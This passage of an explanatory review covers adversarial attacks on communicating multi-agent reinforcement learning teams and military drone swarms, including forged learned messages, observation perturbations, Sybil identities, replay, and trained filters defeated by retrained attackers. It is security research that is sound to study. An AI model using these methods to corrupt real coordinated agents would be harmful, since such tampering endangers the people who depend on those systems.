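The attacker in these experiments doesn't know any parameters, but while it attacks, it needs every agent's current observations and messages. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could get the observations by following the robots around. That may be harder than capturing one drone and extracting the parameters. Recording the training data could also be a problem, because the training buffer had room for about a million entries, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the team's operators might notice someone collecting that much.

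An attacker seems to need recordings of real messages to forge learned ones. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* describes an attacker without recordings that trains its own copy of a perception system on the same data, computes false messages that fool the copy and sends them to the real vehicles. This attack was almost completely ineffective. Two networks with the same design and training data can encode what they see differently, because nothing in training fixes the code. One may put in its tenth channel what the other puts in its third, so a message that deceives the first is close to meaningless to the second.

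The researchers solved this by letting the attacker eavesdrop. They added a discriminator, a network that tries to tell real messages from the copy's, and trained the copy to fool it. The copy's messages began to resemble the real ones, and false messages transferred much better. The attacker didn't need to know what the vehicles had seen when they sent the real messages. Teams that share raw observations lack even this protection, because an attacker who knows the sensor format already knows how their messages are encoded.

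*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested how little information an attacker needs, using attacks that slightly change observations on 22 tasks. One of them, Misalign, needs only recorded observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, which is possible because the agents all observe the same world. It then searches for small changes that make this prediction as wrong as possible. In StarCraft, for instance, units win by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy. If each unit sees a different enemy as the weakest, they spread their fire.

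A second attack, Hadamard, works without reading anything. It adds a fixed amount to some numbers in an agent's observation and subtracts it from others, using a different pattern for each agent. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that they shift any two agents' observations in unrelated directions. For observations of four numbers, one agent's pattern could be (+, +, +, +) and another's (+, −, +, −).

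In 6 of 10 foraging tasks, at least one of Misalign and Hadamard matched or outperformed an attacker that had trained an imitation of the team on observations and actions. In two StarCraft tasks, Misalign came close to a white-box attack. The imitation attacker had only 5,000 timesteps of data, the same as Misalign, and might have done better with more. Misalign needed as few as 1,000. Hadamard was less consistent, outperforming every type of random noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks but only barely in three of the six StarCraft tasks.

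These results don't transfer directly to messages. When agents share raw observations, a false message can contain the same data as a false observation, but the victim still has correct readings from its own sensors, which an attack on observations would corrupt. When agents send learned messages, Hadamard's fixed patterns would alter a code the attacker doesn't know, and it is an open question whether that would mislead the receivers.

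An attack described as "black-box" can also have demanding training requirements that the term doesn't make clear. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its setting as strictly black-box because the attacker sees only the team's observations and actions. The attacker trains imitations of the agents and uses them to compute false observations. But a separate network decides whom to attack, and it learns by repeatedly attacking the real team, with the negative of the team's reward as its own reward, so an attacker who has only recordings could not train it.

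| Attack | Parameters? | Needed for preparation | Needed during the attack | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standen and colleagues' gradient ranking | Yes | Some unattacked episodes, to set thresholds | The agents' current inputs | Messages to one victim |
| Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack | No | Observations, actions, reward and practice on the team | The state of the environment | Observations of one agent |
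| Wu and colleagues' learned flips | No | Recorded observations, messages and actions | All observations and messages | Messages to any agent |
| Misalign | No | Recorded observations | All observations | Observations |
| Hadamard | No | Number of agents, size and range of observations | Nothing | Observations |

### Which message, which victim, which moment

Standen and colleagues grant their attacker full knowledge because they want to find the worst case. At each timestep the attacker may alter a few of the messages that reach one agent. It begins with a loss, a number that is high when the victim is likely to act as the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker how strongly each number in a message affects it. For the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, the attacker adds up the sizes of these effects:

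$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

where $L$ is the loss and $m_{ij,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message. A high $P_{ij}$ means that a small change to the message would have a large effect. The attacker uses this score for all three choices. It selects the messages with the highest scores, picks the agent whose selected messages have the highest total, and strikes only when that total exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold makes it strike more often.

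The usual loss rewards any change of action, which wastes effort when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives. Suppose the victim estimates the values of three actions as 5, 4 and 1. The maximum loss pushes it towards the action worth 1, which would do the most harm but may be hard to achieve with a small change. The weighted loss pushes it towards both inferior actions in proportion to how much worse they are than the best, so the gaps of 1 and 4 give weights of 20% and 80%.

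In the large Traffic Junction, with up to 20 cars sharing raw observations, the maximum-loss attack lowered the return from −28.2 to −218.4 and raised collisions from 0.14 to 18 per episode when applied at about half of the timesteps. Attacking at about a quarter of the timesteps caused roughly two thirds of that drop in return. Attacking at three quarters did less damage than attacking at half, with a return of −177.6. A threshold low enough to allow that many attacks also allows them at moments when a forced change is harmless, though this alone wouldn't explain why the total damage fell.

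The researchers also swapped the components of their attack one at a time. These are the returns in the same task, again with about half of the timesteps under attack:

| Choice of messages | Usual loss | Weighted loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −31.0 | −219.6 | −227.7 |
| Ranked by gradient | −31.7 | −210.6 | −218.4 |

Ranking the messages made almost no difference here, but the choice of loss had a very large effect. The effect of the loss is surprising at first, because a car in Traffic Junction can only go or stop, so all three losses push the victim towards the same alternative to its best action.

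The explanation is probably timing, because the attacker also uses the gradient of the loss to decide when to attack. If a car gives its preferred action a probability of 99%, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 0.01, while the gradient of the weighted loss contains a factor of 0.99. An attacker using the usual loss therefore skips the moments when the car is sure of its action and attacks when it is unsure. But cars tend to be unsure when the choice hardly matters and sure when a collision is close. This explanation is supported by an older attack that used the usual loss and random messages but chose moments when the victim strongly preferred one action. It lowered the return to −188.7 by attacking at about half of the timesteps.

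Ranking the messages helped the attacker more in the diagonal Predator-Prey task. With the weighted loss and three quarters of the timesteps under attack, the return fell from 35.6 to 17.1 with ranked messages and to 20.8 with random ones. Across the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, ranking was at least about as damaging as random choice in 29. The complete attack was the most damaging in half of the 30, where it improved on the older attacks by an average of 42%. In the other half, an older attack did as well or better, so no single attack finds the worst case in every combination.

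Choosing victims well also helps attackers who know much less. The prediction network in Misalign shows which agents' observations are easiest to predict from the others, and these are likely to contain what most of the team agrees on. When *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used this network to choose the targets of the Hadamard attack, foraging teams lost on average a further 11.5% of their original return. Warehouse and StarCraft teams lost about 6% more. Chen and colleagues built their method around victim selection. At each timestep, their attacker chooses one agent and then the action that agent should take. They report that it outperformed four other attacks across eight tasks while making smaller changes to the observations.

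### Is a small vocabulary safe?

When the cars in the large Traffic Junction used RIAL, with its vocabulary of four words, Standen and colleagues' maximum-loss attack hardly affected them. Their return was −24.9 when about half of the timesteps were attacked and −25.8 without an attack. The attack changed the victim's action so rarely that the rate rounds to zero, and the small improvement in return is well within what different random episodes could produce.

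In the navigation task, where attacks had also helped the observation-sharing team, the improvement was real. Some attacks at about a quarter of the timesteps raised the RIAL team's return from 0.68 to almost 1.4 and the average number of agents at the goal from 1.85 to about 2.4 of three. The same attacks at three quarters of the timesteps reduced the return to about zero, so a defender who had tested only the lower rate would have concluded that the attacks were beneficial.

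RIAL was also vulnerable in some tasks. In diagonal Predator-Prey, the maximum-loss attack lowered the return from 35.5 to 29.7. The predators caught as many prey as before, so the whole loss came from failed attempts, which the reward formula implies rose from about 10 to about 22 per episode. In the large Traffic Junction, one of the older attacks raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67 per episode, although it too changed almost none of the victim's actions at the timesteps it struck. The harm may have come later, through the internal state that RIAL's network carries forward. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because Standen and colleagues grouped episodes by how often the attack struck, and the episodes in which it struck most may have had heavier traffic to begin with.

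This robustness may come partly from the rules of the test rather than from RIAL itself. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, which was never enough to turn one of RIAL's words into another. It could move (1, 1) only as far as (0, 1), halfway to the word (−1, 1). Words that differ in both numbers are about 2.8 apart, so it could cover only about a third of the distance between them. A network trained on four widely separated inputs can easily learn to tolerate such changes.

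The same budget may have let the attacker distort shared observations much more. If an observation marks an empty cell with 0 and an occupied one with 1, a change of 1 is enough to make a car appear or disappear. In that case the attacker could completely falsify what one team shared but only partly falsify the other team's messages, so the difference between −218.4 and −24.9 is weak evidence about which way of communicating is safer.

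Wu and colleagues' results suggest what an attacker could do without that restriction. Their messages are also symbols, but the attacker can flip a bit completely, so the channel allows every altered message. Under those rules, symbolic messages did not protect the team. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many altered messages were probably words that the receiver had never seen in training, and it could have reacted to them erratically. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 words, and a speaker with three colours to name will use only a handful. A receiver in RIAL has learned all four words, so it would respond to a false one as it had been trained to, and the harm would come from acting on wrong information rather than from erratic behaviour.

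Standen and colleagues suggest a simple correction for teams with a fixed vocabulary, in which the receiver replaces any invalid message with the nearest valid one. In their RIAL experiments, this would have undone every change that fell short of the exact midpoint between two valid messages. It would not stop an attacker who sends a valid but false message. They also note that its value depends on how many valid messages there are and how far apart they are.

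A small vocabulary also makes the most damaging false message easier to find. Each message can be replaced with only three other words, so with 19 senders, a white-box attacker who may replace one message would have 57 possibilities to check at each timestep. Checking them all would find the most damaging option for that timestep without using gradients. Standen and colleagues did not test this attack on RIAL.

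## Would ordinary security stop these attacks on a real drone swarm?

Ordinary security would stop most outsiders. A receiver that checks a keyed code on every message can reject altered or forged ones, so the tampering attacks described so far would fail unless the attacker also had a key. The check would not stop a captured or infected drone, which signs its false messages with a valid key. It is harder to judge how much any of this matters to swarms now in use, because public descriptions of them mostly cover routes, assigned targets and human operators, with little detail on the messages drones send each other.

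### What each protection prevents

Encryption scrambles a message so that only holders of the key can read it. This alone would hamper Wu and colleagues' attacker, which learns from recorded messages, because it could record only scrambled ones. But encryption alone doesn't guarantee that a message arrives unchanged. Some common ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit during transmission flips the same bit in the decrypted message. The attacker couldn't read the bits it flipped, so its attack would be closer to the random flips that did less harm in all of Wu and colleagues' tests.

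A message authentication code protects the content. The sender runs the message and a secret key through a function whose output, the tag, nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and drops the message if the tags differ. A digital signature does a similar job, but the sender signs with a private key and everyone else holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. A captured drone can forge messages from any teammate if all the drones share one authentication key, but if each has its own signing key, it can send false messages only under its own name.

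A valid tag doesn't show when the sender wrote the message. An attacker could record a report that a cell is empty, including its tag, and retransmit it after another drone has entered the cell. Replay protection puts a counter or timestamp inside the authenticated content, and the receiver rejects anything older than what it has already accepted. Replay is a particular problem for learned policies because the old message is genuine and resembles those used in training, so a filter that looks for abnormal messages has little to detect.

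| Attack | Encryption alone | Shared-key code with timestamps | Individual signatures with timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping to collect training data | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Tampering or injection by an outsider | Unreliable | Stops it | Stops it |
| Replay of an old message | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Captured drone posing as a teammate | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
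| Captured drone lying under its own name | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Jamming | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Authentication therefore removes some of the attacks in the experiments and limits others. Standen and colleagues' attacker could no longer choose at every timestep whose messages to alter. The lying team members studied by Xue and colleagues and by Blumenkamp and Prorok could still lie. Wu and colleagues' attack falls in between. In Predator-Capture-Prey, an enemy who had captured one of the three observers would control a third of the bits that reach each capture agent, but the researchers didn't measure how much damage that would do. In Speaker-Listener, capturing the only speaker would give the enemy the whole channel.

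### A parity bit and a keyed code

Wu and colleagues assume that the team has no defence, and they concede that even a parity bit might expose their bit flips. A parity bit records whether a message has an odd or even number of ones. The message 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If an attacker flips the first bit, the message becomes 0011, which has an even number of ones, so the receiver detects the change. If the attacker flips the first two bits, the message becomes 0111, which still has three ones, so the receiver doesn't detect the change.

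A parity check would catch most random changes made by an attacker unaware of it. Suppose each of the three 16-bit messages carried its own parity bit and the attacker flipped four of the 48 message bits at random. All three messages would pass only if each contained an even number of flips, which happens about a quarter of the time. An adaptive attacker would learn to flip bits in pairs within a message, or to flip the parity bit too. The parity rule is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who can change a message can also make its parity correct. Longer checksums catch more transmission errors but have the same weakness.

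An attacker who knows how a keyed code computes its tags still can't produce a valid one without the key. Each attempt is a guess, and its chance of success depends on the length of the tag.

### Signing messages on a small drone

MAVLink, a protocol that many drones use to communicate with ground stations, offers a documented example of what this costs. It was designed for links between an autopilot and its controller, so it shows what small drones can afford rather than what swarms use among themselves. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, version 2 of the protocol can append 13 bytes to each message: one byte to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for the tag. The tag is

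$$\text{tag} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key} + \text{header} + \text{payload} + \text{checksum} + \text{link} + \text{time})$$

where the plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end and SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length output that looks random. The key is 32 bytes long. MAVLink calls the tag a signature, but in the usual terms it is an authentication code, because sender and receiver hold the same key.

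A forger who guesses has one chance in 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) of succeeding on each attempt. At a thousand attempts a second, success would take nearly 9,000 years on average. The timestamp counts in steps of 10 microseconds and must rise with every message on a link. The receiver discards a message if its timestamp is older than the previous one from the same source, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

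Thirteen extra bytes per message are proportionally the largest burden for the compact protocols that researchers developed to save bandwidth. Wu and colleagues' agents send two bytes at a time, so signing would make the content more than seven times as long. A policy that sends 64 numbers of four bytes each would grow by about 5%. Even for compact protocols, the absolute increase is modest, at about one kilobit per second for ten signed messages a second. Public-key signatures are longer. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, which would add about five kilobits per second from each drone at the same rate.

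Distributing the keys for signing messages is a bigger problem than the extra bytes that signing adds. MAVLink's guidance is to create the key on one machine, often the ground station, and pass it to each drone over a secure connection such as a USB cable. Somebody therefore has to handle every drone before it joins the team. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, this open-source autopilot enforces the rule by ignoring any attempt to set a key over a radio link, so a remote attacker can't replace the key.

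The same precaution makes it hard to expel a lost drone. If the team shares one key, all the other drones need a new one, and those already in the air can't receive it that way. Individual signing keys would make expulsion easier, because the others could just delete the lost drone's public key from their lists. But they would still have to find out that the drone had been captured, and an authenticated order to delete its key would have to reach all of them over a network that the enemy may be jamming. A third option is to give every pair of drones its own secret key. This also prevents a captured drone from posing as another, but 25 drones need 300 such keys, and each broadcast needs a separate authentication tag for every receiver.

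According to PX4's documentation, the software keeps the signing key in a file on the drone's memory card, and anyone who holds the card can read it. Dedicated security chips can make the key harder to extract, but an enemy who has taken over the drone's software doesn't need to extract it, since the drone will sign whatever that software gives it. Signing also leaves the messages in plain text, so an eavesdropper can still collect the recordings that a learned attack requires.

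Default settings weaken the protection further. Signing in PX4 is off unless the operator sets both a parameter and a key, and even then a few kinds of safety message are exempt because the devices that send them may not support signing. Replay protection also depends on a saved timestamp. MAVLink recommends saving it at least once a minute, but PX4 saves it on a proper shutdown. Most crews pull out the battery instead, so the saved timestamp usually dates from the day someone installed the key.

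### One transmitter posing as many drones

A team that combines messages by majority or median relies on each sender having one vote. The drone that flew to the median of eight reported positions stayed at 10 m despite one false report of 810 m. If the attacker invents seven more teammates, eight of the fifteen reports are false and the median becomes 810 m. No rule that gives each name one vote can prevent this, because the attacker can always invent more names.

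Computer scientists call inventing fake teammates a Sybil attack. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) cites John Douceur's proof that such attacks are always possible in a practical distributed network without a central authority. A drone team has such an authority if someone fixes its membership before take-off. If each drone has its own signing key, receivers can ignore any name without one. But if the whole team shares one key, a captured drone can use it to invent as many teammates as it likes. Gil and colleagues add that keys are difficult to maintain when robots often join and leave.

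Gil and colleagues instead check where a radio signal comes from. A signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflection from walls and objects, so it arrives from several directions with different strengths. This pattern, which they call a spatial fingerprint, depends on where the transmitter is. Ten fake robots that all transmit through one antenna have nearly the same fingerprint, whatever positions they report. Measuring direction normally takes a large array of antennas. Gil and colleagues used two antennas 20 cm apart on a small quadrotor and spun it in place so that it could sample the signal from many angles and combine the samples as if it carried an array.

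The quadrotor uses the fingerprints to calculate a confidence $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each robot it hears. The expected value of $\alpha$ is close to 1 for a genuine robot and close to 0 for an invented one. The method uses ratios of signal measurements, so an attacker gains nothing by giving each invented robot a different transmission power. That trick works against older methods that compare only signal strength.

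The researchers tested this in an indoor room with up to ten wheeled robots, one of which could pose as several more. They classed a robot as fake if $\alpha$ was below 0.5.

| Attacker | Fakes caught by fingerprint | Genuine robots wrongly flagged | Fakes caught by signal strength | Genuine robots wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
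| Varying its power | 100.0% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

All these percentages match counts out of 27 fakes and 33 genuine robots. If those were the samples, 96.3% means the method missed one fake, and the true detection rate could be as low as about 81%. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 3% to 6% per robot would give a team of ten honest robots between a one-in-four and a nearly one-in-two chance of losing at least one to a false alarm.

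Gil and colleagues then used $\alpha$ in two tasks. In the first, two quadrotors positioned themselves to serve three ground robots while an attacker reported ground robots that didn't exist. Each robot's influence on the quadrotors' positions was multiplied by its $\alpha$, so the false robots had little effect. Across 12 runs, the quadrotors ended up 0.02 m from their ideal positions on average. Without the defence, the maximum distance averaged 3.77 m. In the second task, a quadrotor delivered packages to two genuine customers while an attacker reported six false addresses. It flew 41.78 m on average when it treated every address as genuine, and 10.91 m when the false addresses were known. The signal-strength check reduced the distance to 20.92 m, and fingerprints reduced it to 12.05 m. The remaining error is larger in this task because a delivery drone has to either visit an address or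 skip it, and can't give it a small weight.

These numbers probably would not carry over to a swarm in open air. In a chamber without reflections, a fingerprint contains only a single direction, and a genuine robot almost in line with the attacker also looked fake. An angle of 3° was enough to separate them. That is about 60 cm at the 12 m used in the test but more than 50 m at 1 km, so a receiver far from the rest of a swarm might confuse honest neighbours with one another. Gil and colleagues also assumed that each attacker had only one antenna, and they considered lies only from the robots being served, not from the quadrotors.

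Later work has tried to reduce the equipment needed and strengthen the guarantee. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) criticizes earlier methods for observing signals passively and needing bulky equipment with several antennas. Its robots have one antenna and a set of small tags that reflect incoming signals in turn, which creates extra signal paths to compare. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that noise makes any guarantee from radio signals probabilistic. It proposes counting all copies of a cloned robot as one type because they carry the same digital signature. Extra copies then add no influence, but the signatures require the keys that fingerprints were supposed to make unnecessary.

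None of these checks exposes a captured drone that sends one false message under its own name, because its antenna, position, key and fingerprint are all genuine.

### What swarms in the field run

The word "swarm" covers very different systems. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, where people routinely apply it to large raids by Shahed attack drones. Drones sent in large numbers don't need to communicate with each other.

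Some coordination works without radio messages. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes the Russian V2U attack drone, whose wing colour shows its place in the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target, but a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may go ahead of its turn and lead its followers to do the same. One error can therefore spread through the group without anyone sending a false message.

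In other systems a person or a central program does most of the coordinating. In November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Multi-drone control* (2026) that a battalion at the front was delivering cargo with groups of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and a person takes over each drone for the last minutes of its flight. The ministry credits the system with doubling the number of deliveries within a month. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Auterion in which an operator picked five points on the image of a tank from the lead drone's camera, and each of five drones steered itself to its own point.

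The products of two Ukrainian companies come closer to a communicating team. Drones using Sine Engineering's Pasika navigate to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator assigns targets. Swarmer's first reported success was with a group of one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and The Straits Times reports that the company has tested groups of up to 25. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Рои дронов*, that the drones organise themselves and navigate relative to each other.

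Swarmer says its software has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to РБК-Україна's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США*. That figure may include missions in which few drones coordinated with each other. But Danylo Tsvok, who heads a Ukrainian defence ministry centre for AI, told AFP that swarms were still in the testing phase, in a report carried by The Standard, *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. In the same report, Swarmer's US chief executive said the technology could not yet be trusted to decide what is a valid target.

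These accounts fit hand-written coordination, in which engineers decide what the drones report and how each report affects the plan. None of them describes drones that learned what to send through reinforcement learning. Companies and armies don't publish their software, so some swarms may use learned components, but there is no public basis for assuming that an attack on CommNet or TarMAC would work on a swarm now in service.

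False messages can also mislead drones that coordinate by hand-written rules. A drone that accepts a false position will swerve to avoid a drone that isn't there, and one told that another drone has taken its target will leave the target alone. An advantage of these rules is that engineers can read them and add limits, for instance on how far a teammate can plausibly move in a second. Such a limit is hard to apply to a vector of 64 learned numbers, because the vector has no obvious meaning. However, an enemy who works out the format of readable messages can write false ones without a neural network.

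### What research policies for drones exchange

Learned messages are found in research systems. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026) train drones to position themselves as radio relays for moving users on the ground. Every 0.1 seconds, each drone sends its neighbours a vector of 64 numbers that summarises what it has observed. The receiver weights these vectors much as TarMAC does, so a false vector can raise its own weight. The weighted sum also includes the receiver's own vector, which gives some protection, but that vector's share of the total weight isn't fixed.

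A drone counts as a neighbour in this system if its signal is strong enough. This rule models the limits of radio realistically, but a strong signal shows only that a transmitter is close or powerful, so anyone who built the system would have to add authentication. The researchers report about 12% more coverage than a standard learning method, in a simulated 100 × 100 m area with no attacker.

*Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (Mahran, Gamal and colleagues, 2026) brings drones to a common position with even less communication. Each drone uses information from only two neighbours. A policy trained with three drones worked with up to 250, though the larger groups ended up more spread out because information travelled slowly between them. If one neighbour sends false information, half of what the drone receives is false, which breaks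 the assumption behind majority defences that fewer than half is false. Even in a group of 250, the other 247 drones can't help because the victim doesn't use information from them.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send one of 128 symbols. Each symbol fits into seven bits, so a MAVLink signature would be about fifteen times as long as the message it protects. The researchers convert the learned policies into decision trees, whose behaviour a computer can check. With five drones, the trees reproduced the original policy with 97.9% fidelity. An engineer might be able to read a tree and see in advance how a drone would respond to a false symbol.

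These policies do not yet resemble equipment used in the field. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026), which deals with missing messages rather than false ones, still lists physical drone swarms as a next step. Learned policies do run on real drones, however. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) flew five drones indoors and outdoors with a policy trained in simulation, but the drones exchanged no messages.

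Choi and colleagues designed a swarm whose drones don't communicate, partly because communication can be jammed. Only the leader knows the destination. The followers use laser scanners to detect nearby drones and obstacles, and their policy keeps them close to the group and prevents collisions. They don't know which drone is the leader, so they follow it only because the group moves with it.

With this design, an attacker has no message to falsify, and a captured follower can't reveal the destination. The weakness is in the sensors instead of the radio. If followers stay close to anything they take for a teammate, an intruding drone might draw them away, although the researchers didn't test this. Followers also can't learn about anything outside their own view, which limits what the team can do.

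### Would an enemy bother with false messages?

Jamming takes far less preparation than the learned attacks. An enemy needs a powerful enough transmitter in the right place, but no keys, recordings or knowledge of the policy. To use a learned attack against a team that authenticates its messages, an outsider would first have to capture a drone or infect its software. An enemy who only wants the swarm to fail would probably try jamming first, or shoot the drones down.

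Kupriienko says in the interview with 24 Канал that jamming communication within a group of drones is harder than cutting the group's link to the ground. He says Swarmer built its system to cope with the loss of up to 90% of data packets and with drones that keep dropping out of the network. A drone that loses all contact stops synchronising and doesn't carry out its last task. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it suggests that engineers already design for lost communication. If a team copes well with that, the enemy has a reason to consider deception instead of jamming.

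Heavy message loss also makes deception easier. Suppose a drone has seven honest teammates, each message has a 10% chance of arriving, and a captured eighth teammate is close enough to be heard reliably. Nearly half the time, the drone will receive only the false message, so a majority vote would have no other messages to count. Waiting for repeated messages would help, but the drone would then be acting on older information.

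An enemy would most likely get around authentication by capturing a drone, since drones often crash or land in enemy territory. Using the captured drone to deceive its team is harder, because the enemy has to get it working, return it to the team before anyone revokes its key, and know what false messages to send. For many purposes, studying the drone would be more valuable. Deception is worth the effort when the enemy wants something jamming can't provide, such as luring the team to a particular place or making it fail without the operators realising it is under attack.

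A Hoover Institution note predicts that groups of drones will make decisions collectively before long, and it treats false messages within such groups as a serious danger. It recommends narrow optical beams, which are harder to intercept and jam than radio, and quantum key distribution, which reveals attempts to intercept a key in transit. Both protect the link between drones, but a captured drone can still use the keys in its memory, however they were delivered. The note's more modest proposal, in which one valuable drone directs many cheap ones that carry only optical receivers, may protect better against capture. A captured cheap drone could not send false messages to the others, although the whole group would depend on the drone in charge.

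Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, make the fullest case that enemies will choose deception. They expect opponents to use AI to shape what drones observe, what they tell each other and what they learn from the results. In their account, a distributed team is resilient because it tolerates noise, delays and small disagreements, but this also lets an attacker keep each falsehood within the range that every drone accepts as normal. No component fails and nothing happens that would trigger an alarm, but the errors build up until two drones act on incompatible plans, for instance when each plan assumes that the other drone is covering an area. Imani and Lan think the best moments for this are when the team replans, hands over a task or reassigns roles.

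Imani and Lan wrote a position paper, with no experiment and no recorded case of such an attack. The Hoover note doesn't describe a case either, though an army whose swarm had been deceived would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Standen and colleagues' experimental results support part of the argument, since they suggest that an attack's timing matters a great deal. The idea that small, plausible falsehoods are enough has less support, because the false messages that Xue and colleagues examined didn't look like honest ones. Imani and Lan also expect attackers to study each new defence and adapt to it, which experiments can test.

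## Can a defence be trained against attackers, and does it survive when they adapt?

Researchers can train a defence that undoes most of the damage done by one attacker, but retraining the attacker can bring much of that damage back. Xue and colleagues trained a message filter that brought the return of an attacked CommNet team almost back to normal. When they retrained the attacker against the filter, the return fell again, by about 30% in one task and 20% in the other. In later defences, the team trains against many different attackers or with its most important messages missing. Both helped against attackers that the team hadn't met in training, but those attackers weren't necessarily optimised against the defence.

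### A filter that detects and repairs messages

The filter handles every message before it reaches a receiver and leaves the team's own policies unchanged. It works as follows:

1. A network called the detector reads a message and estimates the probability that it is false.
2. The filter makes a random decision with this probability. If the detector's estimate is 90%, the filter treats the message as false nine times out of ten.
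3. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each message that the filter treats as false with an estimate of the original. All other messages pass unchanged.
4. The communication protocol combines the results as usual and delivers them.

Xue and colleagues train both networks together by maximising

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)\right] + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot \log h(m)\right] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\left[(m^{out} - g(m))^2\right]$$

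Here $h$ is the detector and $g$ is the reconstructor. The first term is the PPO objective from their attack, except that the advantage $A_i$ now estimates how much the decision about message $i$ helped the team. The second term rewards the detector for agreeing with $y$, the true label of each message. The researchers added it because training by trial and error alone could easily produce a poor detector. The last term penalises the reconstructor for output that differs from the honest message $m^{out}$. They also train the reconstructor on honest messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

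The last two terms require knowing which messages are false and what the originals contained. This information is available only in a simulator, where the researchers run the attack themselves. A deployed team sees only the messages that arrive, so it can't keep training this filter when a new attacker appears. Its designers have to anticipate the attackers or use a filter that learns from honest messages alone.

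The reconstructor also works on one message at a time, so it can't compare a message with what other agents sent or with what the sender could have seen. It can therefore recover only the information that remains in the false message, and it probably does this by learning how one particular attacker distorts messages. If an attacker always adds 3 to a number, the reconstructor learns to subtract 3 and recovers the number exactly. If the attacker then switches to subtracting 2, the same correction leaves the number 5 too low, when without it the number would be only 2 too low. Real attackers vary their distortions with the situation, but a reconstructor that has learned those distortions has the same problem when the attacker changes them.

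### Recovery against a fixed attacker

The researchers trained the filter against an attacker whose policy was frozen, then tested it against the same attacker. With the filter, the CommNet teams' return approached its original level. On the easy Traffic Junction, the attack had lowered TarMAC's success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.41%. On the hard version, the attack had lowered it from 94.9% to 88.75%, and the filter raised it to 93.23%.

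In both the easy and hard versions, the filter recovered about 73% of the loss. The evidence is better for the easy version, where the 95% confidence intervals with and without the filter don't overlap. On the hard version, the interval around the filtered result is ±8.11 points, much wider than the gain. Even on the easy version, the filter would be inadequate for real cars, since 3.6% of episodes still failed, compared with 0.1% before the attack.

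With NDQ, the filter raised the win rate to about 60% in the StarCraft task with three banelings and about 55% in the task where a scout directs two fighters. It also restored coordination in teams of four with two compromised agents, although this took many more training steps.

Xue and colleagues tested whether both networks matter by disabling one at a time. When they replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, the teams barely recovered. The teams also did poorly when the filter repaired a randomly chosen agent's message instead of using the detector. The researchers conclude that both networks are essential, but they compared them with unnecessarily weak alternatives. Random messages can themselves do serious harm, as Ma and colleagues found, so a fairer test of the reconstructor would compare it with dropping suspect messages. A fairer test of the detector would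 pass every message through the reconstructor, which has learned to leave honest ones unchanged.

### Retraining the attacker

All of these results are for an attacker that doesn't react to the defence. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against the filtered CommNet team. This adaptive attacker was still black-box, because it learned which false messages got through from the team's losses and did not need the filter's parameters.

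With the filter, the team's return fell by around 30% in the Predator-Prey task without a penalty for failed catches, compared with 40% under the original attack on the unprotected team. In the task with a penalty, it fell by around 20%, compared with 33%. These figures suggest that the filter prevented about a quarter of the damage in the first task and two fifths in the second. It may have prevented more, because the researchers stopped the original attack at preset thresholds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

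The retrained attacker also significantly lowered NDQ's win rate, so the problem isn't specific to CommNet. The researchers describe a single filter as brittle and easily exploited. Such a filter's performance against the attacker it was trained on is weak evidence of how it will perform against one that can train against it.

### Defence as a game

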